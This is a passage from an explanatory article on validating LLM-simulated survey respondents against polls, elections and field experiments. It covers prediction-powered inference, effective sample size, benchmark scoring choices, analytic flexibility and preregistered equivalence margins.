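Which data a simulation should match depends on what it is for. Recht distinguishes forecasts, which have an outcome to check them against, from measurements, which don't. Recht sees nothing wrong with forecasting an election without talking to anybody, but is much more sceptical of using simulated people to measure opinion. *AI polls are fake polls* similarly argues that the main purpose of a poll is to gather new data, not to make predictions.

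The distinction between matching a survey and matching reality matters most when people misreport what they did. In Mercer's survey, 84% of people who said they were registered voters also said they had voted in 2024. A higher-quality estimate based on validated voting data was about 77%. Removing people who failed the trap questions raised the survey figure to 87%, so bogus respondents don't explain the excess. A simulation that gives 77% would miss the survey result by 7 points even though it matches the better estimate of turnout.

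Purchase intentions, such as those in the surveys Maier and colleagues used, raise the same problem. A simulation that matches them can predict sales only as well as the intentions do.

Opinions can also change between the survey and the simulation. When the weekly poll repeated a question, typically after 12 days, the two results typically differed by about 3 points for a share near 50%. Part of this difference is sampling error, so opinions probably changed little. Over several years, opinions may change a great deal, and a model that accurately describes today's public will then not match an old survey.

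A poll can also be a poor guide to an election. Before the August 2026 Democratic Senate primary in Michigan, polls showed Abdul El-Sayed ahead by at least ten points. He won by about one, according to the Washington Examiner's *What went wrong with the polls in the Michigan Senate race?* (2026). A simulation that reproduced those polls exactly would have overstated his margin by about nine points or more.

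### The 2026 Senate elections

Verasight's test on 14 Senate races avoids several of these problems, because the researchers fixed the simulated forecasts five weeks in advance and scored them against votes. The typical error in the margin was 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for polling averages.

A useful baseline would be to predict that every state repeats its 2024 result, because the personas already contain much of that information. The simulation was least accurate for young voters, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. Party and past votes are weak predictors for many of these people, so the simulation depended more on the model itself.

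The simulation leaned Republican by an average of 5.7 points compared with the votes, but by only 1.9 points compared with the polls, because the polls also leaned Republican. A researcher who had checked it against polls before the election would have missed two thirds of its bias.

The polls' error of 6.4 points doesn't show how well they measured opinion at the time, since some voters may have changed their minds in the following five weeks. Final polls also varied widely in accuracy, so whether a simulation is "as good as a poll" depends on the poll. *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026) compared five organisations in six close Senate races, although not all of them polled every race. Their average absolute errors in the margin ranged from 2.1 points for the *New York Times* and Siena to 7.2 for Emerson. These figures are not directly comparable with Verasight's,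 because they cover fewer races and give large misses no extra weight.

Verasight sells human surveys, and Morris also publishes election forecasts at FiftyPlusOne (Morris, 2026, *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*). *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (FiftyPlusOne, 2026) explains why the site refuses to include simulated polls. These interests can't influence the vote count, but the researchers built the simulation themselves, and a company that specialises in simulations might have built a better one.

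No simulation company seems to have replied to the Senate test yet, though some have defended the general approach. In Semafor's *No people, no problem*, Fink of Aaru, one such company, argued that with real respondents, "You never know if someone is telling the truth." Aaru's polls used about 5,000 simulated people, took at most 90 seconds, and cost less than a tenth as much as a human survey. *AI polling company defends wrong predictions on the US election* (Mendoza, 2024) reported that Aaru then got most of its predictions for the 2024 presidential election wrong but maintained that its method was better than traditional polling.

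Pew's trap questions show that the complaint about honesty has some basis. But language models also learn about opinions largely from what people say, so replacing respondents with models doesn't remove the problem. Ben Warner, co-founder of the simulation company Electric Twin, describes a narrower aim in *AI polls are fake polls*. The company starts with a lot of data about, say, 5,000 people and tries to predict how they would answer another question. These predictions are easier to test fairly, because researchers can record them before asking the same people the new question.

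## From a fidelity score to a justified use

Suppose a company's simulated customers gave answers 85% similar to those of real customers in last year's survey, and the company wants to use them for this year's. Hullman and colleagues call this approach "validate-then-simulate". The score applies to the questions the company tested, but this year's survey may depend on something the score didn't measure. Some researchers have generalized much further, for example by concluding from a model's humanlike play in trust games that it can be used to study human trust in general.

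Even a very accurate simulation can give the wrong result if its errors differ between the groups a researcher compares. Suppose half of Democrats and half of Republicans donate to a charity. A simulation is right about 90% of the people in each party, but all its errors among Democrats count non-donors as donors, and all its errors among Republicans count donors as non-donors. It then shows 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans donating, a 20-point gap that doesn't exist. Hullman and colleagues describe a test by Egami and colleagues in which labels that were 90% accurate biased the estimate by roughly 30%. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

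Simulated answers could replace human ones outright under two conditions, according to work by the economists Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan that the same paper summarises. The model's training data must not include the study's scenarios, and the replacement must not change the averages the researcher uses to calculate the result. Checking the second condition requires human answers to the new question, and a researcher with enough of those would not need the simulation.

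Hullman and colleagues accept informal validation for exploratory work, such as finding confusing questions or picking designs to test on people. For claims about people, they want researchers to correct the simulation statistically with human data.

Exploration is also risky, because nobody will test the designs that were screened out. Screening may also achieve very little. In the experiments that Cui, Li and Zhou reran, models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. Suppose 10 of 100 candidate effects are real. At those rates, about 8 real effects and 75 others would pass the screening, so real effects would be no more common among those that passed than among the original 100. Testing only the candidates with the largest simulated effects may work better, if the simulation ranks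 them reasonably well.

### Correcting the simulation with human answers

Prediction-powered inference combines a small human sample with many simulated answers, and it does not require the simulation to be accurate. To estimate a population's average answer, a researcher takes four steps:

1. Simulate many people from the population and average their answers.
2. Put the question to a smaller random sample of real people, and simulate those same people.
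3. Subtract each simulated answer from the real one and average these gaps.
4. Add the average gap to the average from step 1.

In the ten-person example, the people average 3.2 and their twins 3.3, so the average gap is −0.1. If twins of 10,000 other people from the same population average 3.5, adding the gap gives a corrected estimate of 3.4. If all the twins answered one step higher, the average for the 10,000 twins would be 4.5 and the gap would be −1.1, so the corrected estimate would still be 3.4.

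Newer versions of the method also give the simulated answers a weight, w:

estimate = w × average of the many simulated answers + average of (human answer − w × simulated answer)

The estimate is the ordinary human average when w = 0 and the four-step version when w = 1. Researchers choose the weight that makes the estimate most precise.

The method makes several assumptions. The people in the small sample and those represented in the large simulation must come from the same population, or the researcher must know how to reweight them. Both groups must be simulated with the same model, prompt and kind of profile. The researcher can't use the human answers to train or tune the simulation beforehand, because the measured gaps would then be too small. The human sample must be large enough to give a stable estimate of the average gap. Even then, the method's guarantee applies to its performance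 over many samples, not to any single one. The correction moves the estimate towards what the survey would have found, so it reproduces any errors caused by bogus respondents.

### How many people the simulation adds

The correction removes the simulation's average error whatever the simulation's quality. Better simulations make the estimate more precise, and a short derivation shows by how much. The variance of an estimate is the square of its typical chance error. If the simulated answers are so numerous that their average has practically no chance error, all the remaining variance comes from the gaps:

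variance = (σₕ² − 2w·r·σₕ·σₛ + w²·σₛ²) / n

Here n is the number of human answers, σₕ and σₛ are the standard deviations of human and simulated answers, and r is their correlation across people. The variance is smallest when w = r·σₕ/σₛ. Substituting this weight gives

variance = σₕ² × (1 − r²) / n

An ordinary human average has a variance of σₕ²/n, so the combined estimate is as precise as an average from n/(1 − r²) people. This number is the effective sample size.

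| Correlation across people | Effective sample size with 200 human answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 200 |
| 0.20 | 208 |
| 0.50 | 267 |
| 0.80 | 556 |

With a correlation near 0.20, the twins in the 19 American studies would add the equivalent of eight people to a survey of 200.

These figures assume an unlimited supply of simulated people. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula, which replaces r² with r²/(1 + n/N), where n is the number of human answers and N is the number of additional simulated people. With a correlation of 0.80 and 200 human answers, 2,000 simulated people give an effective sample of 478, and 200 give only 294. Each simulated person also needs a profile. If the profiles come from long questionnaires, as in *Twin-2K-500*, collecting them may cost far more than asking the new question.

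The simulation can make the estimate worse if the weight w is badly chosen. If r is 0.20, the two standard deviations are equal and the researcher fixes w at 1, the variance is 1.6 times that of the human answers alone, so the 200 people provide only as much information as 125 would. When the simulated answers are compressed, the best weight may exceed 1. It is 1.56 for the ten twins because their answers are only about half as spread out as the people's.

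A simulation's value for this use therefore depends on its correlation, not its normalised similarity. Predicting a 3 for everyone gives a similarity of 0.75 in the ten-person example but adds no information, because the prediction is the same for people who answer high and people who answer low. If the twins' correlation of 0.80 held in the wider population, using them would multiply the effective sample size by up to 2.8. This would be true even if every twin answered one step higher, which would lower their similarity to below 0.75.

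### Small gains in practice

Hullman and colleagues report that Broska, Howes and van Loon combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones and reached an effective sample size of at most 11,275. By the formula above, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. Krsteski and colleagues increased the effective sample size by up to 14% on two large surveys, using 100 human answers.

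For an experiment, the correlation has to be calculated within each condition. A simulation may reproduce the average difference between conditions without predicting who answers higher or lower than others in the same condition. Wang and colleagues found this in 12 comparisons from *Twin-2K-500*, using published twins based on GPT-4.1-mini. In the framing experiment, the effect was 0.76 standard deviations for people and 0.94 for the twins, but the correlation was 0.003. The highest correlation, 0.26, would increase the effective sample by at most 7%, and it came from an experiment in which the twins' effect had the wrong sign. The median correlation, 0.028, would add less than one person per thousand to the effective sample.

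They also tested whether the twins could make up for the missing participants in a study that had recruited only 90% of its planned sample. This requires r² above 0.10, or a correlation of about 0.32, which none of the 12 comparisons reached. In a separate test on how Democrats and Republicans see each other, where party membership should help the simulations, the highest average correlation among six models was only 0.22, from the newer GPT-5.4.

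*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test against real behaviour. The study used GPT-4o and four open-weight models to simulate participants in two field experiments on COVID-19 vaccination, one in Sweden and one in rural Ghana. Some models received extra training on a pilot sample of a fifth of the participants or villages. Official records showed who had actually been vaccinated.

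In Sweden, the best simulation increased the effective sample by 15%, equivalent to adding about 250 people to the original 1,657. With three simulated people for every human answer, r² in the formula shrinks to 0.75r², and the predicted gains differed from the actual gains by only 0.01 on average. GPT-4o's estimates of vaccination rates were off by 10 to 16 percentage points, but it still raised the effective sample by 6% to 11% because the correction removed its average error and its predictions were still useful for ranking people.

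The gains depended on the simulation giving a probability of vaccination. When Batistoni and colleagues drew a yes or no from each probability, as a simulated respondent would answer, the average gain for the models trained on the pilot fell from 10% to 2%. A simple regression on four questions about vaccine attitudes did about as well as the best model, so the language model added little to the information already in the questionnaire.

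In Ghana, no model's gain in precision was distinguishable from zero. Whether people got vaccinated depended heavily on their village, and the profiles contained little that would predict vaccination in a new village. The human answers came from 45 whole villages. Spreading the same number of participants across 134 of the 182 villages would have improved precision as much as collecting 2.7 times as many answers, far more than any model did.

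### When nobody has answered the new question

Prediction-powered inference needs some human answers to the question of interest. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) considers the harder case in which there are none. A million simulated answers would give a very narrow confidence interval, possibly around the wrong value. In the paper's illustration, the true share is 40% but the simulation's is 60%. With six or fewer simulated answers, the interval is too wide to be useful, and with about 18 or more, it no longer contains 40%.

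Their solution uses similar questions that people have already answered. They find the largest number of simulated answers at which the intervals still contain the human value for nearly all of these questions, then use that number for the new question. After an adjustment for the extra width they build into the intervals, this number estimates how many real respondents would be as informative as the model. They compare the model to a call centre that passes each query to one of a small group of real people. If the group has only 50 people, asking thousands of times gives a more exact description of those 50 but no more information about the public.

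The tests covered eight models, all now superseded, on 385 opinion questions and 412 school mathematics questions. The models' usefulness varied considerably by model and subject. The guarantee holds on average over questions like those already answered, so it may fail badly for a question on an unfamiliar subject.

Neither this number nor the one in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* predicts the gain from adding a simulation to a human sample, because both describe a simulation used alone. If a perfect simulation's answers were shuffled among people, it would still be worth a very large sample on its own, but it would add nothing to prediction-powered inference, because its correlation with people's answers would be zero.

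### Composite scores and tolerances

Some benchmarks combine many comparisons into one score, which requires deciding how large a difference counts as bad. The score can depend heavily on that decision, as it does in SP-ABCBench, a benchmark of attitudes and behaviour in computer security and privacy. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, built it from 15 published studies of people. Four of its 30 tests concern attitudes, 11 concern behaviour, and 15 concern relationships, such as the correlation between two questionnaires.

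For attitudes and relationships, the score is

score = 100 × (1 − difference from the human result / tolerance)

with a minimum of 0. The tolerance is the difference at which the score reaches 0. It is 2 standard deviations for average attitudes, 0.5 for correlations, and 2 for the t-statistics that measure differences between demographic groups.

| Human result compared with simulation | Difference | Score |
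|---|---|---|
| Average attitude, slightly off | 0.25 standard deviations | 87.5 |
| Average attitude, far off | 0.8 standard deviations | 60 |
| Correlation of 0.45, simulated as 0.30 | 0.15 | 70 |
| Correlation of 0.20, simulated as 0 | 0.20 | 60 |

A difference of 0.8 standard deviations scores 60, even though psychologists conventionally call that large. The simulation in the last row also scores 60, despite missing the relationship completely.

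The behaviour tests use a ratio. If 70% of simulated users reveal something private on a casual-looking website and 50% do so on a formal one, the ratio is 1.4. Ratios up to 1 score 50 times the ratio, and higher ratios score

50 + 50 × ln(ratio) / ln(100)

up to a maximum of 100. A ratio of 1.4 therefore scores 54, and simulated users who ignore the website's design altogether score 50. The formula checks the direction of the effect but doesn't include the size of the human effect. If people's ratio was also 1.4, an exact match scores 54 and a gross exaggeration scores more. Some simulations scored above 95 on individual behaviour tests, which requires a ratio above 63. Such a score is poor evidence of realistic behaviour.

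The 12 models averaged between 50 and 64 over all the tests. When Li and colleagues raised and lowered each tolerance by 25%, the rankings hardly changed, with rank correlations above 0.90 and an average shift of less than 1.5 positions. This supports the order of the models, but the formula guarantees some of the stability. On a single attitude test, a smaller difference always gives a higher score, whatever the tolerance, unless both scores are 0. Changing the tolerances mainly changes how much each test contributes to the average.

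The scores themselves are less stable. A difference of 0.5 standard deviations scores 75 with the original tolerance, 67 with the stricter one and 80 with the looser one. The choice of tolerance could therefore change whether a simulation meets a rule such as "use the simulation if it scores at least 70", even if the ranking stayed the same.

### Choosing the method after seeing the results

A researcher who can choose the model, the prompt and the measure after seeing the results can make a simulation look much better than it is. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) simulated 85 people's answers to two questionnaires in 252 ways. One questionnaire was about belief in a just world and the other was about gut feelings towards Black and White Americans. The simulations differed in the model, its randomness or reasoning setting, the amount of demographic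 information it received, and whether it saw the questions together or separately.

The two questionnaires correlated at 0.26 among people, while the simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. GPT-3.5 came closest, at 0.24, but raising only its randomness setting from 1 to 1.5 changed the correlation to −0.18. Simulations that ranked people better on belief in a just world tended to be slightly worse at reproducing the correlation between the questionnaires.

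With only 85 people, the human correlation is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.45. Cummins therefore repeatedly split the people into two halves and used one half to predict the correlation in the other. The typical error was 0.24, compared with 0.26 for the simulations, so much of the simulations' apparent error could be noise in the human data. On average, 45% of the simulations beat the human half, but at least one did so in 99.7% of the splits, so a researcher could easily find a flattering result.

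The problem also affects published work. Cummins repeated a well-known analysis by Argyle and colleagues in 66 ways, using 500 of the original respondents. The analysis measures how closely the relationships among 11 survey items in simulated answers match those in human answers. The original simulation had a correlation of 0.72 with the human pattern. In the 53 versions that produced enough usable answers, the correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. The models in both studies are now old, but researchers using newer ones still have to make the same choices.

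### Deciding on the standard in advance

Preregistration limits this freedom. Before generating any answers, researchers record the intended use, the human data for comparison, the measure of success and the versions of the simulation they will try. They can then report the results of every version, so readers see the whole range.

A held-out human sample shows whether the chosen version works for people whose data weren't used to select it. Cummins split the 85 people in two and picked the simulation that best reproduced the correlation in one half. Its error was 0.003 in that half but 0.381 in the other. With the 500 respondents, the best version's match with the human pattern fell only from 0.88 to 0.80. A held-out sample also has to be large enough for the result to be reliable.

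Wang and colleagues point out that the human answers used to choose or tune a simulation count toward the human data it requires. Suppose a researcher uses 100 people to select a prompt and another 200 for prediction-powered inference. To match the precision of simply surveying all 300, the simulated answers need a correlation of at least 0.58 with the real answers across people, because 200/(1 − 0.58²) is about 300.

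A researcher who wants to claim that a simulation matches people also has to define "close enough". One way is to set an equivalence margin, the largest difference that would be acceptable for the intended use. The researcher sets the margin in advance and claims a match only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within it. The interval is usually 90%, which corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5% level. A common mistake is to treat a difference that isn't statistically significant as a match. This makes a match easier to claim with a small human sample, because small samples rarely reveal a difference.

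Suppose the margin is 5 percentage points, half the people surveyed agree with a statement, and the simulation is large enough to have almost no chance error.

| People surveyed | Share agreeing in the simulation | 90% interval for the difference | Within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 54% | −1.8 to 9.8 points | No |
| 2,000 | 54% | 2.2 to 5.8 points | No |
| 2,000 | 52% | 0.2 to 3.8 points | Yes |

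In the first row, the difference is not significant, but it could be almost 10 points. With 200 people, even a simulation that gave exactly 50% would fail, because the interval would extend 5.8 points either way. No simulation can pass in this example with fewer than 271 people.

The margin should depend on the decision. If a company will launch a product only if at least 40% of customers want it, and it expects the figure to be around 43%, a 5-point margin is too wide. For an experiment, the margin has to be smaller than the effect of interest, or a prediction of no effect could pass.

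A preregistered standard can still be easy to meet. In the vaccination study, every treatment effect from the models trained on the pilot fell within its preregistered 95% prediction interval. But in Sweden, the models trained on the pilot alone had a typical error of 2.3 to 3.0 percentage points, while predicting no effect for every treatment would have given an error of 2.3 points. The only clear effect there was 4.7 points, from paying people to get vaccinated. The human results were too noisy to show whether the models had learned anything about the treatments.
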